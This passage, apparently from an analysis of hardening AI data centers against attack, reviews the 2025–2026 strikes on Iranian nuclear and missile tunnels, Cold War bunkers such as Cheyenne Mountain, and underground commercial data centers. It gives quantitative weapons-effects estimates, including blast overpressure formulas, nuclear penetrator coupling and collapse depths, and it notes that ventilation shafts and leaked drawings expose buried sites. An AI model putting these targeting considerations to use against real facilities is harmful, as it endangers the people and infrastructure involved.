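A rough energy balance shows why a bomb inside the tunnels would be enough. Suppose one carries 2,500 kg of explosive, which releases about 14.5 megajoules per kilogram if it burns completely with the surrounding air. In sealed rooms totaling 50,000 cubic meters, that heat would raise the pressure by about 290 kPa, roughly five to seven times the level that severely damages a reinforced concrete building. Leaks and heat loss to the walls would lower the pressure in real tunnels, but Caine described four such bombs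 per shaft.

Iran had sealed all six tunnel entrances with rock and sand before the raid, according to CSIS's *What Operation Midnight Hammer Means for the Future of Iran’s Nuclear Ambitions*. The fill would have kept a missile from flying in, but it may have worsened the damage from bombs that came down the shafts, because it would have slowed the escape of hot gas.

Satellite images don't fully match Caine's account. They show six holes, which CSIS's *Damage to Iran’s Nuclear Program* interprets as two bombs dropped on each of six points. If nearly every bomb went down one of two shafts, there should be fewer holes, unless some bombs landed beside the opening or were aimed at smaller shafts nearby. In an old photograph of the site, Caine did point out a main exhaust shaft with a ventilation shaft on either side. The Media Line's *Strike on Iran’s Nuclear Program* reports that the Institute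 for Science and International Security, a Washington research group led by David Albright, saw two clusters of craters and thought that one of them marked a hidden service structure.

Two GBU-57s hitting the same spot in solid rock should threaten a hall buried under roughly 40 to 70 meters of it, so on CSIS's reading the rock alone would still have protected the plant at Fordow. But CSIS also thinks the shafts carried the blast down to the plant. The strike is therefore good evidence that a straight shaft can cancel the rock's protection, but it does little to show that a GBU-57 can break through 80 meters of rock.

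### What the bombs did inside Fordow

Outside experts have not inspected the halls. Caine said that the damage estimate rested on modeling and that the military leaves the formal assessment to the intelligence agencies. The agencies' early findings appeared to differ widely from those of other governments.

| Who | When | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) | Within two days | Severe damage likely; nuclear program set back by months; low confidence |
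| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | June 23, 2025 | Expects "very significant damage" at Fordow |
| Israel Atomic Energy Commission | By June 26 | Fordow's critical infrastructure destroyed, plant inoperable |
| Iran's foreign ministry | By June 26 | Nuclear installations "badly damaged" |
| CIA | June 25 | Several key facilities destroyed; years to rebuild |
| Pentagon spokesman | Early July | Program set back one to two years |

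Hegseth read out most of these statements at the same briefing. The IAEA's comes from Scientific American, and the Pentagon spokesman's comes from Croucher (2026), *Iran's real fortification at Pickaxe Mountain is doubt*. Every body in the table that commented on damage thought it was serious, and the disagreement is mostly about the nuclear program as a whole. A country with hidden centrifuges and a stock of enriched uranium might recover in months even if one plant is a total loss, so the DIA's estimate doesn't contradict the claim that the bombs wrecked Fordow.

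Independent analysts disagreed over how much the holes prove. ThePrint's *Post-US strike satellite images show ‘severe damage’ to Fordow, but experts disagree* quotes one who thought the bombs had punched through, but says there was no confirmation that they had destroyed the plant. Iran's later actions are better evidence. Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso report in *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* that in late July 2025 crews built roads to the two shafts and put up a crane beside one, probably to inspect the damage. The crews then filled in the holes. In November the tunnel entrances were still full of soil. Iran may have found little worth saving, or it may have expected another attack on anything it reopened.

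### Natanz

The enrichment halls at Natanz are much shallower. Published descriptions of their cover range from about 8 meters of soil and concrete to more than 20, far less than the 95 to 120 meters of soil calculated as necessary to protect against one GBU-57. Two bombs made a hole directly above a hall. Albright and colleagues overlaid an image of the hole on one from the construction period and concluded that the bombs had probably entered the hall. The IAEA also saw signs of direct impacts on the halls. This is the clearest case of a GBU-57 penetrating the cover itself, and the one in which the calculation left the least doubt that the cover was too thin.

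Accounts of American intelligence on Natanz differ. According to the Daily Herald, a congressional aide told reporters there was no reason to doubt that the underground halls there were gone, though the evidence was weaker than for Fordow. Particle.news' *US Assessment Finds Fordow Crippled by June Strikes* describes a mid-July US review according to which Natanz was only partially damaged and could resume enrichment within months. The crater and the IAEA's reading make the aide's account more likely.

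Days before the American bombers came, Israel wrecked the main power supply and backup generators at Natanz. On June 16, Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said there was no sign of a physical attack on the underground hall but that the loss of power might have damaged the centrifuges. If so, Israel had disabled much of the plant without penetrating the hall's roof.

By November 2025, Iran had not repaired the electrical equipment, but it had scattered at least 19 of the site's chillers around the complex, probably to protect them from a second attack. Albright and colleagues call the chillers valuable and hard to replace. The chillers could not cool the plant from where they stood, and the plant wasn't running.

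### The Isfahan tunnels

At Isfahan, the United States attacked the entrances of a tunnel complex north of the main nuclear site instead of trying to penetrate the rock above it. The complex has three entrances, and Albright believed it was even deeper than Fordow, according to The New Arab's *Did US destroy Fordow or just delay Iran nuclear programme*. A submarine fired Tomahawk cruise missiles, which can't penetrate that far. The missiles hit the entrances, and the institute concluded that they had also destroyed the ventilation, Iran International reports.

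Nobody outside Iran knows what happened in the tunnels. Albright and colleagues say the Tomahawks may have carried a newer warhead that penetrates better, or leftover missile fuel may have added to the explosion. In either case, a blast through the doors could have done severe damage. The Pentagon did not answer when the institute asked which warhead it had used.

Iran probably got in through the northern entrance before the end of June 2025, days after the strike. It then closed the entrance for several weeks to rebuild it, and added two thick barriers so that a missile couldn't fly straight at the door. Delrue (2026) reports in *Satellite images Show Iran Repairing and Fortifying Sites Amid US Tensions* that Iran had buried all three entrances itself by February 2026. Barry reports in *New Satellite Images Show Iran Expanding Defenses Around Esfahan Nuclear Tunnel Complex* that Iran put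 roadblocks in front of them during the war that followed. The tunnels are thought to hold much of Iran's highly enriched uranium, which can be stored with little power and without anyone going in.

### The missile tunnels in 2026

The war that began on February 28, 2026 tested entrance attacks on a much larger scale. Iran keeps ballistic missiles and their launch trucks in tunnels, many of them in granite. Globes' *Iran’s underground missile bases immune to attack* counts at least 27 such bases with at least 107 tunnels. It cites an estimate by Alma, an Israeli research institute, that American and Israeli aircraft hit 77 percent of the tunnel openings in the first three weeks.

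Analysts said the entrances were targeted because there were many sites and the United States had few bombs that could reach the rooms, according to To Vima's *Iran's underground missile cities have become one of its biggest vulnerabilities*. An American military official later told The New York Times that aircraft had often bombed the ground around granite sites, burying the sites without destroying them, according to Ynetnews.

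Closing the tunnels reduced the number of missiles Iran fired, but Globes reports that engineering vehicles were working near the entrances within a day or two. Aircraft often hit the digging machines, but crews kept digging. Iran continued firing throughout the war at a much lower rate, according to GDN Online's summary of a CNN analysis of satellite images.

Iran sped up its digging after the ceasefire in early April. A little over seven weeks later, it had used bulldozers and dump trucks to reopen 50 of the 69 struck entrances that CNN examined at 18 bases. The bases averaged nearly four struck entrances each, so most of them probably had at least one open entrance. Experts thought about 1,000 missiles remained underground and doubted that strikes at ground level had damaged many of them.

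Caine had said in April that the United States had struck more than 450 missile storage facilities and that "all of these systems are gone," according to The Times of Israel's *Satellite images show Iran rapidly rebuilding sites* (2026). The number may well be right, but a strike on an entrance doesn't destroy what is behind it. The reopened tunnels and the missiles that Iran kept firing both count against his conclusion.

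| Site | When closed | Progress in reopening |
|---|---|---|
| Isfahan, northern entrance | June 22, 2025 | First access probably within days; regular vehicle traffic only after about July 22 |
| Isfahan, middle entrance | June 22, 2025 | Largely clear by October, but no image showed the door open by November 20 |
| Isfahan, southern entrance | June 22, 2025 | Still blocked on November 20 |
| Fordow, all entrances | Before June 22, 2025, by Iran | Still blocked on November 2 |
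| Kangavar missile base, two entrances | March 2026 | Dug out within weeks, with a newly paved road |
| Dezful missile base, five entrances | March 2026 | Four open by May 12 |
| Missile base north of Kermanshah | Start of the 2026 war | Crews still clearing tunnels in early June |
| 18 missile bases, 69 entrances | February–April 2026 | 50 open about seven weeks after the ceasefire |

The dates for Dezful come from L'Orient Today's *Iran has cleared most tunnel entrances at its missile facilities*, and those for Kangavar and Kermanshah from The Daily Wire's *Satellite images show Iran rapidly rebuilding missile bases and infrastructure*. All the dates depend on when a satellite passed over, so an entrance may have opened earlier than the table shows. Even when an entrance is open enough to let a truck out, the tunnel behind it may still need lights, drainage and air.

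Fighting resumed in July. In The Jerusalem Post's *Iran reportedly fixing sites bombed by US, Israel faster than anticipated*, Ran Kochav, a former head of Israel's air defenses, credited Iran with "very impressive industrialization and reconstruction capabilities." *Construction Of Iran’s “Eagle 44” Underground Airbase Hasn’t Stopped Despite War* (Ellis-Jones, 2026) reports that construction was continuing in October at an airbase with underground hangars that earlier strikes had hit. *Satellite Images Reveal New Construction Near Iran Missile Sites* (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026) describes November images that show digging and new buildings near two major missile sites.

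### The mountain nobody bombed

The 2026 campaign did little new damage to enrichment sites, according to an analysis by Albright's institute described in The Jerusalem Post. Cook reports in *What a US nuclear strike on Iran’s Pickaxe Mountain could look like* (2026) that the United States and Israel had not struck Pickaxe Mountain, a granite tunnel complex 2 kilometers south of Natanz, by early November 2026, although President Trump had repeatedly threatened to. Israeli intelligence reportedly believes that Iran moved centrifuges there in the fall of 2025.

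Analysts estimate its depth at 80 to 100 meters from the amount of rock that Iran dug out, but CSIS warns against trusting these estimates because a tunnel that slopes down produces as much rubble as a level one. The entrances have a U-shaped bend, which keeps a missile from flying down the tunnel and weakens a blast wave on its way in. It is unknown whether the ventilation shafts are as exposed as Fordow's.

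Depth only partly explains the restraint. *Why the US and Israel have not struck Iran's Pickaxe Mountain* (Ben-Yishai, 2026) lists three conditions for an attack: proof of nuclear activity inside, a fresh supply of heavy penetrators, and planning accurate to within meters. CSIS suggests that the Pentagon might settle for collapsing the entrances with cruise missiles, as at Isfahan. The lack of an attack therefore doesn't confirm that 80 or 100 meters of granite would hold, but it does suggest that a deep site with few known weak points makes an attacker hesitate. That hesitation is useful to an owner even if the rock never has to stop a bomb.

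Iran seems to have drawn the same conclusion. i24NEWS's *Satellite images reveal the rapid construction of an underground site in Iran* (2026) describes another complex being built quickly in late November, though its purpose is unknown.

### Missiles, centrifuges and servers

Iran's quick recovery is much less reassuring for a cloud company than for a missile force. A missile can sit behind a blocked door for seven weeks and still work when bulldozers clear the entrance, but a data center's customers lose service as soon as its servers stop. If a data center took as long to reopen as the typical Iranian tunnel did, most of its customers would have left by then.

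A blocked vehicle entrance wouldn't necessarily stop the servers. It would keep out trucks and technicians, but electricity, heat and data can travel by other routes. If those all stayed open, the site could run until something broke that needed a spare part from outside. Losing the cooling is far more urgent. A hundred AI racks at 100 kilowatts each would heat 50,000 cubic meters of air by 30°C in about three minutes if the heat had nowhere else to go. The attacks on Natanz's power supply and Fordow's ventilation are therefore closer to the main threat to a data center than the attacks on missile tunnels.

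Servers tolerate a power cut better than centrifuges do. A centrifuge can shake itself apart if it slows down without control, so cutting the power at Natanz may have permanently ruined machines. A server usually restarts after losing power, and a training run loses only the work since its last saved copy. But the blast pressure that Caine described at Fordow would smash racks and coolant pipes about as thoroughly as it smashed centrifuges, and in a data center with one large connected hall it would reach all of this equipment.

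Iran's practice of sealing entrances before an attack is mostly useless to a data center. A company could plug its vehicle tunnels for a few weeks, but it can't plug the openings that carry out heat without shutting down. It might accept a short outage to save the hardware, which makes more sense for a cluster that trains AI models than for one that handles payments.

Repairs also differ in what they require. Iran cleared tunnels with ordinary construction machines and plenty of labor, as any country with a mining industry could, but fixing broken chillers and transformers requires factories. Natanz went five months without electrical repairs, which is a poor guide to how long such work takes because the plant had no working halls to supply. Iran's decision to scatter its chillers is still worth copying, at least for spares.

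Croucher argues that an attacker's uncertainty about whether a strike has worked protects Pickaxe Mountain more than its granite does. A public cloud service lacks this protection because its customers report an outage within minutes and notice when service returns, so the attacker knows when to strike again. A private training cluster reveals less, but its waste heat may still show from above whether it is running.

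Attackers may also find a data center easier to study than Fordow. Caine said that one American officer, soon joined by a second, spent more than 15 years studying Fordow's digging, rubble, shafts and every piece of equipment that went in or out. A commercial owner shares drawings with builders, equipment suppliers, insurers and planning offices. A leak revealing the position of one ventilation shaft could reduce protection by more than another 20 meters of rock would add.

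## Cheyenne Mountain and protection against nuclear weapons

The complex inside Cheyenne Mountain, near Colorado Springs, is the best-documented attempt to keep computers running through a nuclear attack. The United States dug it in the 1960s as an operations center for NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America. Like Fordow's designers, its designers had to protect the openings for people, air and power, but against weapons hundreds of thousands of times more powerful than a GBU-57.

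### Rooms inside the granite

Work began in 1961, and the center started operating on April 20, 1966, according to NORAD's *Cheyenne Mountain Complex* (2013). Crews removed 693,000 tons of granite, or about 240,000 cubic meters. The project cost $142.4 million, roughly $1.4 billion at 2026 consumer prices.

Route Fifty's *Computers, bodies warm up DOD's cold mountain* (1998) and Gillert's *Mountain Nerve Center Remains Relevant to Warfighting* (1998) both cite a much larger figure, an estimate by Congress's auditors that rebuilding the complex would cost $18 billion. Inflation alone would have raised the original price to only about $700 million by then. The estimate may include decades of added electronics, and it is a poor guide to the cost of digging.

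Official descriptions usually place the complex under 2,000 feet (610 meters) of granite. The summit is about 750 meters above the entrance, which makes that much cover plausible for rooms well inside the mountain. C&E Museum's *Pinetree Line Miscellaneous* describes three main chambers, each 14 meters wide, 18 meters high and 179 meters long, and four smaller ones that cross them. More than 110,000 rock bolts hold the walls and roofs together. Near the end of the digging, crews found a fault in the roof where two chambers cross, and the builders spent $2.7 million on a concrete dome to support the roof there.

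Fifteen steel buildings, connected by flexible passages, stand inside the chambers without touching the rock. They rest on 1,319 steel springs, which let them move 30 cm in any direction. According to Route Fifty, the springs can reduce a shock of 13 g to 1 g. If the 30 cm movement and the 1 g describe the same shock, the formulas for shock mounts given earlier imply a spring that bounces about 0.9 times a second and a floor that suddenly moves at 1.7 meters per second. That is close to the 2 meters per second used earlier as the limit for a buried data hall. The buildings' welded steel walls also weaken the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion, a burst of radio energy that can destroy electronics far beyond the reach of the blast.

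### A tunnel that lets the blast pass

A road tunnel about 1.4 km long, open at both ends, runs through the mountain. The doors to the chambers are in the side of the tunnel, about half a kilometer from the north portal. A blast wave that enters one portal can run past the doors and leave through the other. If the tunnel ended at the doors, the wave would reflect off them, and in a blast as strong as the tunnel can reportedly withstand, the reflection would multiply the pressure by about seven.

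The main doors weigh about 25 tons each and open outward, so pressure in the tunnel pushes them against their frames. They stand open in peacetime. *The Secret World of NORAD* (Air & Space, 2018) describes how an incoming blast would slam them shut, but staff would surely want to close them sooner. The wave would travel the half kilometer from the north portal in well under a second. According to Lee (2016) in *CMAFS*, the hydraulics take up to 20 seconds to close the doors, and guards need 40 seconds by hand. The design therefore depends on warning, which a command that tracks missiles is likely to have but a commercial data center may not.

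Air ducts need faster protection. Sensors at both portals detect the pressure wave and trigger blast valves, which sit in concrete bulkheads on the air intake, air exhaust, water, fuel and sewer lines. The distance between the portals and the valves gives the valves time to close. They have to reopen after the wave passes because the diesel generators need air.

### Stored water and heat

The complex normally gets its power from the city of Colorado Springs, but six 1,750-kilowatt diesel generators can replace that supply. It also stores enough food and water to sustain hundreds of people for about a month.

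Even with the computers of 1998, the complex had too much heat. It had no furnaces, and its deputy civil engineer told Route Fifty that "for the most part all we do is cool the buildings." Gillert writes that the complex had no air conditioners, but the engineer's account is more believable, and Route Fifty lists chillers totaling 2,250 tons of refrigeration capacity, or about 7.9 megawatts.

Reservoirs cut into the rock store water from a spring inside the mountain. C&E Museum puts their total capacity at 1.5 million US gallons. *Cheyenne Mountain Complex*, an archived encyclopedia entry, lists that amount as the water supply, plus a 4.5-million-gallon reservoir that serves as a heat sink, absorbing heat that the cooling system can't release outside. Warming 4.5 million gallons by 20°C absorbs about 400 megawatt-hours. The chillers at full capacity would take about 50 hours to add that much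 heat, while a data center using a gigawatt would take 24 minutes.

### What the mountain was built to survive

Planners first thought of the complex as protection against long-range Soviet bombers. The official fact sheet gives no size or distance for the bomb it had to withstand. Military Wiki repeats the usual figures, which are a 30-megaton explosion within 1 nautical mile (1.85 km) and a pressure of 600 pounds per square inch (4,100 kPa) at the tunnel. One megaton is 1,000 kilotons. These figures should be treated as folklore until someone produces the design documents, but they do fit together. The American physicist Harold Brode's formula for an explosion on the ground is:

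P = 644 × Y/r³ + 222 × √(Y/r³)

P is the overpressure in kPa, Y is the yield in megatons and r is the distance in kilometers. For 30 megatons at 1.85 km, the formula gives about 3,500 kPa.

The formula also shows why accuracy mattered. A one-megaton warhead produces 4,100 kPa at about 560 meters. If half of a missile's warheads land within 3 km of the aim point, only about 2 percent land within 560 meters of it, but if half land within 250 meters, about 97 percent do. At that accuracy, a one-megaton warhead, one-thirtieth the size of the reported design threat, is enough to overload the tunnel.

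Soviet missiles improved in this way. Sevin (2019), in *The MX/Peacekeeper and SICBM*, describes how better accuracy and a growing missile force in the mid-1960s made the Pentagon re-examine whether its land-based missiles could survive. Cheyenne Mountain had the same weakness, because it couldn't move and its location was known. Some versions of the Soviet R-36 missile carried a single warhead of 18 to 25 megatons. By the estimates given below, a 25-megaton explosion on the ground directly above the chambers could bring them close to collapse, even under 610 meters of granite.

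NORAD now runs its daily operations from an ordinary building at a nearby base and has kept Cheyenne Mountain as an alternate command center since 2008. The complex is still useful against lesser threats. In 2015 the military announced a $700 million contract that would move more electronics inside, where rock and steel protect them from electromagnetic pulse.

### Raven Rock and the deeper bunker that nobody built

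Raven Rock, in Pennsylvania near the Maryland border, is the Pentagon's backup command post. It opened in 1953, but planning began before anyone had tested a hydrogen bomb, which can be hundreds of times more powerful than the bombs of 1945. According to most published accounts, its rooms lie under about 200 meters of rock. That was generous protection against the first Soviet bombs, which had yields of tens of kilotons, but a one-megaton explosion on the surface can collapse a large tunnel at about that depth.

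In 1961 the US Air Force began planning a much deeper site, the Deep Underground Support Center, for Strategic Air Command, which controlled American nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. A 1964 Air Force history released by the US Department of Defense describes a center 3,500 feet (1,070 meters) down that could survive a direct hit by a 100-megaton weapon. About 200 people would have worked there, cut off from the surface for up to 30 days.

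The Air Force's own senior council objected in April 1962. It accepted that the center might survive existing weapons but saw no assurance that it would survive future ones, such as penetrators. It also thought it might be unwise to make the nuclear response depend on one fortified place. Planners responded to the concern about penetrators by moving the proposed site more than 4,000 feet underground, in a mine near Cripple Creek, Colorado, and designing the center to withstand 200-megaton weapons that burrow into the ground before exploding. They had no similar solution for the reliance on one place.

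Estimated costs rose to about $200 million, and the opening date slipped from 1965 to 1969. In March 1963 the head of Strategic Air Command, General Thomas Power, told the Joint Chiefs of Staff that he wanted the center at his own headquarters and would otherwise prefer long-endurance aircraft. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara stopped the work that May. The command already had a better alternative in its airborne command posts. Since February 1961 it had kept a converted tanker aircraft flying at all times with a general on board, and by the end of 1963 it had 17 of these aircraft.

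A similar plan for a deep command center under Washington met the same resistance. In January 1964 the Joint Chiefs of Staff advised against funding it because they thought the center would be too small, and that after a direct attack with large weapons the people inside might be unable to get out or communicate. A command post could avoid these problems by operating from an aircraft. A large AI data center can't do that, but its owner can spread the work over several sites.

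### Why a buried warhead shakes the ground harder

A nuclear explosion on the surface, like a conventional one, loses most of its energy to the air. Gsponer estimates that only about 8 percent of the energy of a low nuclear airburst enters the ground. Most of that arrives as X-rays, which heat the surface so fast that it vaporizes and pushes down on the rock below. If the warhead explodes a few meters underground, the surrounding rock absorbs nearly all the energy before it can escape.

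A nuclear weapon needs to explode only slightly below the surface to put much more of its energy into the ground. Gsponer cites a calculation in which a half-kiloton explosion 0.6 meters down put about 30 percent of its energy into the ground, a result confirmed by a nuclear test in Nevada. The National Research Council calculated that a 300-kiloton warhead exploding 3 meters down produces as much ground shock as a warhead with about 20 times the yield, or 6 megatons, exploding in contact with the surface. That factor could range from 15 to 25 for other sites and weapon designs. The gain from burying a conventional bomb is much smaller, a factor of about seven according to the US Army's manual.

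The depth required grows with the cube root of the yield. The council considers a nuclear weapon fully coupled at:

depth in meters = 2.3 × (yield in kilotons)^(1/3)

A weapon must explode 5 meters underground to couple its energy fully to the ground if its yield is 10 kilotons, 15 meters if it is 300 kilotons and 23 meters if it is one megaton. Most of the benefit comes at much shallower depths, which is why 3 meters is enough for a 300-kiloton weapon. The 200-megaton weapons that worried the Air Force would have had to penetrate about 130 meters to couple fully, so a few meters of penetration would have increased their effect far less.

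Damage distance follows the cube root of the yield, so a shock 20 times stronger, equivalent to 20 times the yield, reaches only about 2.7 times as far. A nuclear penetrator appeals to an attacker mainly because it can cause the same damage as a multi-megaton bomb with a much smaller warhead.

### How deep the damage reaches

The National Research Council modeled tunnels 10 to 20 meters wide in sound granite, unlined or modestly lined. It estimated a chance of collapse of about 50 percent where the stress reaches 100 MPa or the rock moves at 5 to 15 meters per second. These tunnels are closer in width to a data hall than to the narrow tunnels used in most tests.

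| Explosion | Depth at which stress falls to 100 MPa | Depth at which rock speed falls to 5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 300 kilotons on the surface | 125 m | 164 m |
| 1 megaton on the surface | 186 m | 247 m |
| 5.6 megatons on the surface | 363 m | 477 m |
| 300 kilotons, 3 m down | 389 m | 464 m |

For an attacker who wants a 95 percent chance of severe damage, the council reduced the reach of the 300-kiloton penetrator to about 250 meters if half the weapons land within 10 meters of the aim point, and to 150 meters if half land within 100 meters. It concluded overall that nuclear penetrators could threaten targets with high probability down to about 200 meters with a yield of 300 kilotons and 300 meters with one megaton.

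Those two depths mark where an attacker stops being confident of destroying the target, although news reports often treat them as the point where safety begins. An owner who wants to be confident of surviving needs more depth, because even 400 meters of granite leaves a tunnel with about an even chance of collapse under an accurate 300-kiloton penetrator. The servers need still more cover than the tunnel does. Spring-mounted racks might survive ground motion of 2 meters per second, and extending the council's curves to that speed gives a required depth of roughly 420 meters for a one-megaton surface explosion and at least 650 meters for the 300-kiloton penetrator.

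Gsponer gives a lower estimate, that the B61-11, the American nuclear penetrator that entered service in 1997, can reach targets 30 to 100 meters below the explosion. By his account, the bomb buries itself 3 to 6 meters deep and has a yield of at most 340 kilotons. He also rejects claims that a stronger version could crush targets 300 meters down, because penetrating 30 meters deeper would add only 30 meters to its reach.

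Gsponer and the council disagree mostly because Gsponer assumes the best underground construction, while the council assumes ordinary tunnels. An owner could build a small, heavily lined control room to Gsponer's standard, but the council's figures are the safer basis for halls full of racks. In the nuclear tests in granite, every structure in an excavation 5 meters or more across collapsed completely.

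Both sets of figures are imprecise. Only eight underground nuclear tests exposed tunnels to damaging shocks, and only two of those were dedicated experiments in granite. The council warns that estimates of stress or rock speed at depth can be wrong by a factor of two, even without considering the tunnel itself.

The United States dropped plans for a stronger nuclear penetrator in 2005, but it announced a new bomb, the B61-13, in 2023 and finished the first one in 2025. The B61-13 has a yield of about 360 kilotons and a guided tail kit, and the Pentagon describes it as a weapon for harder and larger military targets. It lacks the B61-11's reinforced penetrating case. If it exploded on the surface, it would reach only slightly deeper than the 300-kiloton surface burst in the table, but even a shallow burial would increase its reach considerably. Its accuracy is the more certain advantage, because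 a bomb that lands almost directly above the hall loses little of its reach to horizontal distance.

### What more depth buys

The required yield rises with the cube of the distance, so if a facility is twice as deep, an attacker needs a weapon about eight times as powerful. At some depth, the attacker has no weapon large enough. The largest warheads in service are probably Chinese ones of about 5 megatons, so a data hall under a kilometer of good granite should survive any single warhead that explodes on the surface.

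Three estimates made decades apart support roughly that depth. In 1962 the Air Force thought 1,070 meters would be enough against 100 megatons. In *Deep Basing Concept (Horizontal Egress)*, an early-1980s study of hiding missiles in tunnels, Wooster calculated that 100 megatons would break a tunnel at one point if it were 3,000 feet (914 meters) down in dry, soft rock. Scaling the council's 5.6-megaton case up to 100 megatons gives about 950 meters. The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the last two estimates probably rest on much the same few nuclear tests, and the Air Force made its estimate before most of those tests took place.

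Wooster, an engineer at Boeing, added that an attacker unsure of the calculation might use eight times as much, or 800 megatons, and would therefore look for other ways to stop the base. He assumed that nothing on the surface would survive and that the attacker would know the position of everything underground. His missile base would have to be completely sealed, exchange no air or coolant with the surface, and dig its own way out. It would also spread missiles, crews and power plants along the tunnels, so that one successful hit could not destroy them all.

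He worried about waste heat even for a missile base, because the dry rock he preferred insulates well. A large AI data center would have to stop computing if it were sealed. Deep burial could protect its chips and stored data from a nuclear attack, but the attack would destroy the chillers, substations and cables on the surface.

Fallout would also make repairs take longer than after a conventional attack. A 300-kiloton weapon would have to explode about 800 meters down, in a carefully plugged hole, for the ground to contain its fallout. No penetrator comes close to that depth, so a nuclear attack on a buried site would spread fallout around it. Crews would have to wait for the radiation to fall, or decontaminate the area, before they could clear a portal.

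### "Withstands a hydrogen bomb"

A claim that a shelter can survive a hydrogen bomb means little unless it specifies the bomb's yield and distance, because any building would survive a distant enough explosion. Bunker operators and journalists sometimes make this claim about shallow shelters. A well-known example is Pionen, a data center under about 30 meters of granite in Stockholm.

The National Research Council puts the hardness of shallow underground bunkers at 50 to 100 pounds per square inch. The table compares the upper figure, 690 kPa, with the 4,100 kPa often quoted for Cheyenne Mountain. The distances come from Brode's formula for an explosion on the ground.

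| Yield | Distance at which pressure falls to 690 kPa | Distance at which pressure falls to 4,100 kPa |
|---|---|---|
| 300 kilotons | 0.7 km | 0.4 km |
| 1 megaton | 1.1 km | 0.6 km |
| 25 megatons | 3.2 km | 1.6 km |

A good shallow bunker in a targeted city could therefore survive a one-megaton bomb exploding 2 km away, but not the same bomb exploding on its roof. By the council's figures, a bomb of about 4 kilotons, less than a third of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, could collapse a wide hall under 30 meters of granite if it exploded on the ground directly above.

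## Data centers in bunkers, mines and mountains

Most underground data centers occupy existing caves, mines and military shelters, as Miller (2026) notes in *Inside the World of Underground Data Bunkers*. Companies began moving into them in the mid-1990s, after bombings in London, New York and Oklahoma City made city centers look unsafe for computers, according to DCD's *From the mushroom cloud to cloud computing* (2025). These companies inherited rock cover whose thickness suited a miner or a civil defense office decades ago, so whether it is thick enough to protect against a modern weapon is partly luck.

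### Pionen

In 1943, Sweden built Pionen inside a granite hill in central Stockholm to shelter essential government staff. Bahnhof, an internet provider, reopened it as a data center in September 2008 and rents out space for customers' servers. WikiLeaks kept servers there in 2010.

The site covers only about 1,000 square meters, half of it for servers, and Data Center Map's *Bahnhof* lists its capacity as 0.8 megawatts (MW). That could power at most eight of the 100-kilowatt AI racks described earlier, before counting cooling.

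Bahnhof's chief executive, Jon Karlung, said in an interview in *The Art of the Data Center* (Alger 2012) that Pionen's computers would probably survive a hydrogen bomb that hit somewhere in Stockholm, even if people did not. He excluded a bomb "outside the door", so his claim is more limited than Pionen's reputation for being able to withstand a hydrogen bomb. It is plausible for a one-megaton explosion more than a kilometer or so away. Karlung also said that the shelter was originally designed for this, which can't be right because it predates nuclear weapons, although Sweden may have strengthened it during the Cold War.

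By the earlier estimates of required cover, 30 meters of sound granite should keep a well-bolted hall standing after one hit from a 2,000 lb penetrator. It is borderline against a 5,000 lb penetrator and slightly too thin against a GBU-57. If the 30 meters runs from the street down to the floor, the rock above the ceiling is several meters thinner.

The servers are more fragile than the hall. Those estimates assume racks on spring mounts, but Alger describes an ordinary raised floor at Pionen. If racks without springs fail when the floor suddenly moves at 0.4 meters per second, then by the same equations they need about 17 meters of rock to survive a drone and 38 meters to survive either a ballistic missile or a 2,000 lb penetrator. Pionen's servers are therefore probably safe from drones, but a heavier weapon might stop them without bringing down the roof.

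Bahnhof considered cooling the site by piping heat into the granite, but Karlung was told that the boreholes would run under several hundred homes and that the mountain would eventually warm up. A rough calculation supports this, since 0.8 MW would heat a cube of granite 100 meters on each side by about 1°C a month. Bahnhof uses outside air and conventional chillers instead. Waste heat goes into Stockholm's district heating system, according to All Things Nordic's *Beneath Stockholm* (2026).

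A ventilation shaft runs to the top of the hill, and Karlung considered putting an elevator in it. A shaft wide enough for an elevator is also wide enough for a BLU-109 bomb, which is about 37 cm across. Bahnhof has not said whether the shaft bends or has a blast valve. The attack on Fordow suggests that a customer worried about air attack has reason to ask about the shaft before the granite.

### Boyers

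Iron Mountain's data center at Boyers, Pennsylvania, an hour north of Pittsburgh, is in a former limestone mine that was never a bunker. Miners worked there from 1902 until the early 1950s, and the rooms they left only had to support the ground above them. Companies have used the mine for storage since 1954. It still holds the retirement papers of federal employees, and the data center's customers include federal agencies, the backup company Carbonite and Marriott, which uses it for disaster recovery.

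Iron Mountain's *Western Pennsylvania Data Center* puts the site 220 feet (67 meters) underground, with 330,000 square feet (31,000 square meters) of server space and 15.5 MW of power. The US Department of Energy's *Iron Mountain Data Centers* gives a depth of 200 feet (61 meters). The first source gives the area of the underground reservoir that cools the servers as 100 acres, but the second gives 35, as does Iron Mountain's *W. Pennsylvania data center (WPA-1)*. The smaller figure is safer for planning.

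Pumps lift cold water from the reservoir into heat exchangers, where it picks up the servers' heat before flowing back. The system started up in 2013, and in 2018 Iron Mountain added a chiller plant on the surface for extra reliability and cheaper cooling in winter. The Department of Energy says the reservoir can supply cool water indefinitely if the chillers fail.

Calling the reservoir's cooling "unlimited" overstates what it could do at full load. A 35-acre reservoir absorbs about 165 megawatt-hours of heat for every meter of depth and every degree Celsius it warms. If it is 3 meters deep and can warm by 10°C, it could absorb the heat from a 15.5 MW load for about 13 days, or somewhat longer with help from the surrounding rock and fresh groundwater. That is far longer than most data centers could manage, since they store only enough chilled water for a few minutes. Wrecking the chillers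 at Boyers would not stop the servers as long as the pumps had power. A one-gigawatt data center would use up the same reservoir's cooling capacity in about five hours.

Boyers also has more cover than most commercial sites, and more than the 33 to 55 meters of sound rock needed to protect against one GBU-57. By the equations used earlier, the shock from one bomb would move the ceiling at about 0.6 meters per second. That is enough to bring down loose rock and perhaps stop servers without spring mounts, but too little to collapse a sound tunnel. If two bombs hit the same spot, it is uncertain whether the tunnel would survive.

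The mine may be weaker than those figures suggest. Because miners removed the limestone, much of what remains overhead may be softer rock and soil, which a bomb penetrates more easily. Limestone mines also tend to have wide, flat ceilings of layered rock, which shed slabs more readily than arched ones.

Miller reports that a single road leads to the entrance, where Iron Mountain keeps armed checkpoints. A single entrance is easy to guard against intruders, but one accurate bomb there could keep out repair crews and spare parts.

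### Two mountains in Norway

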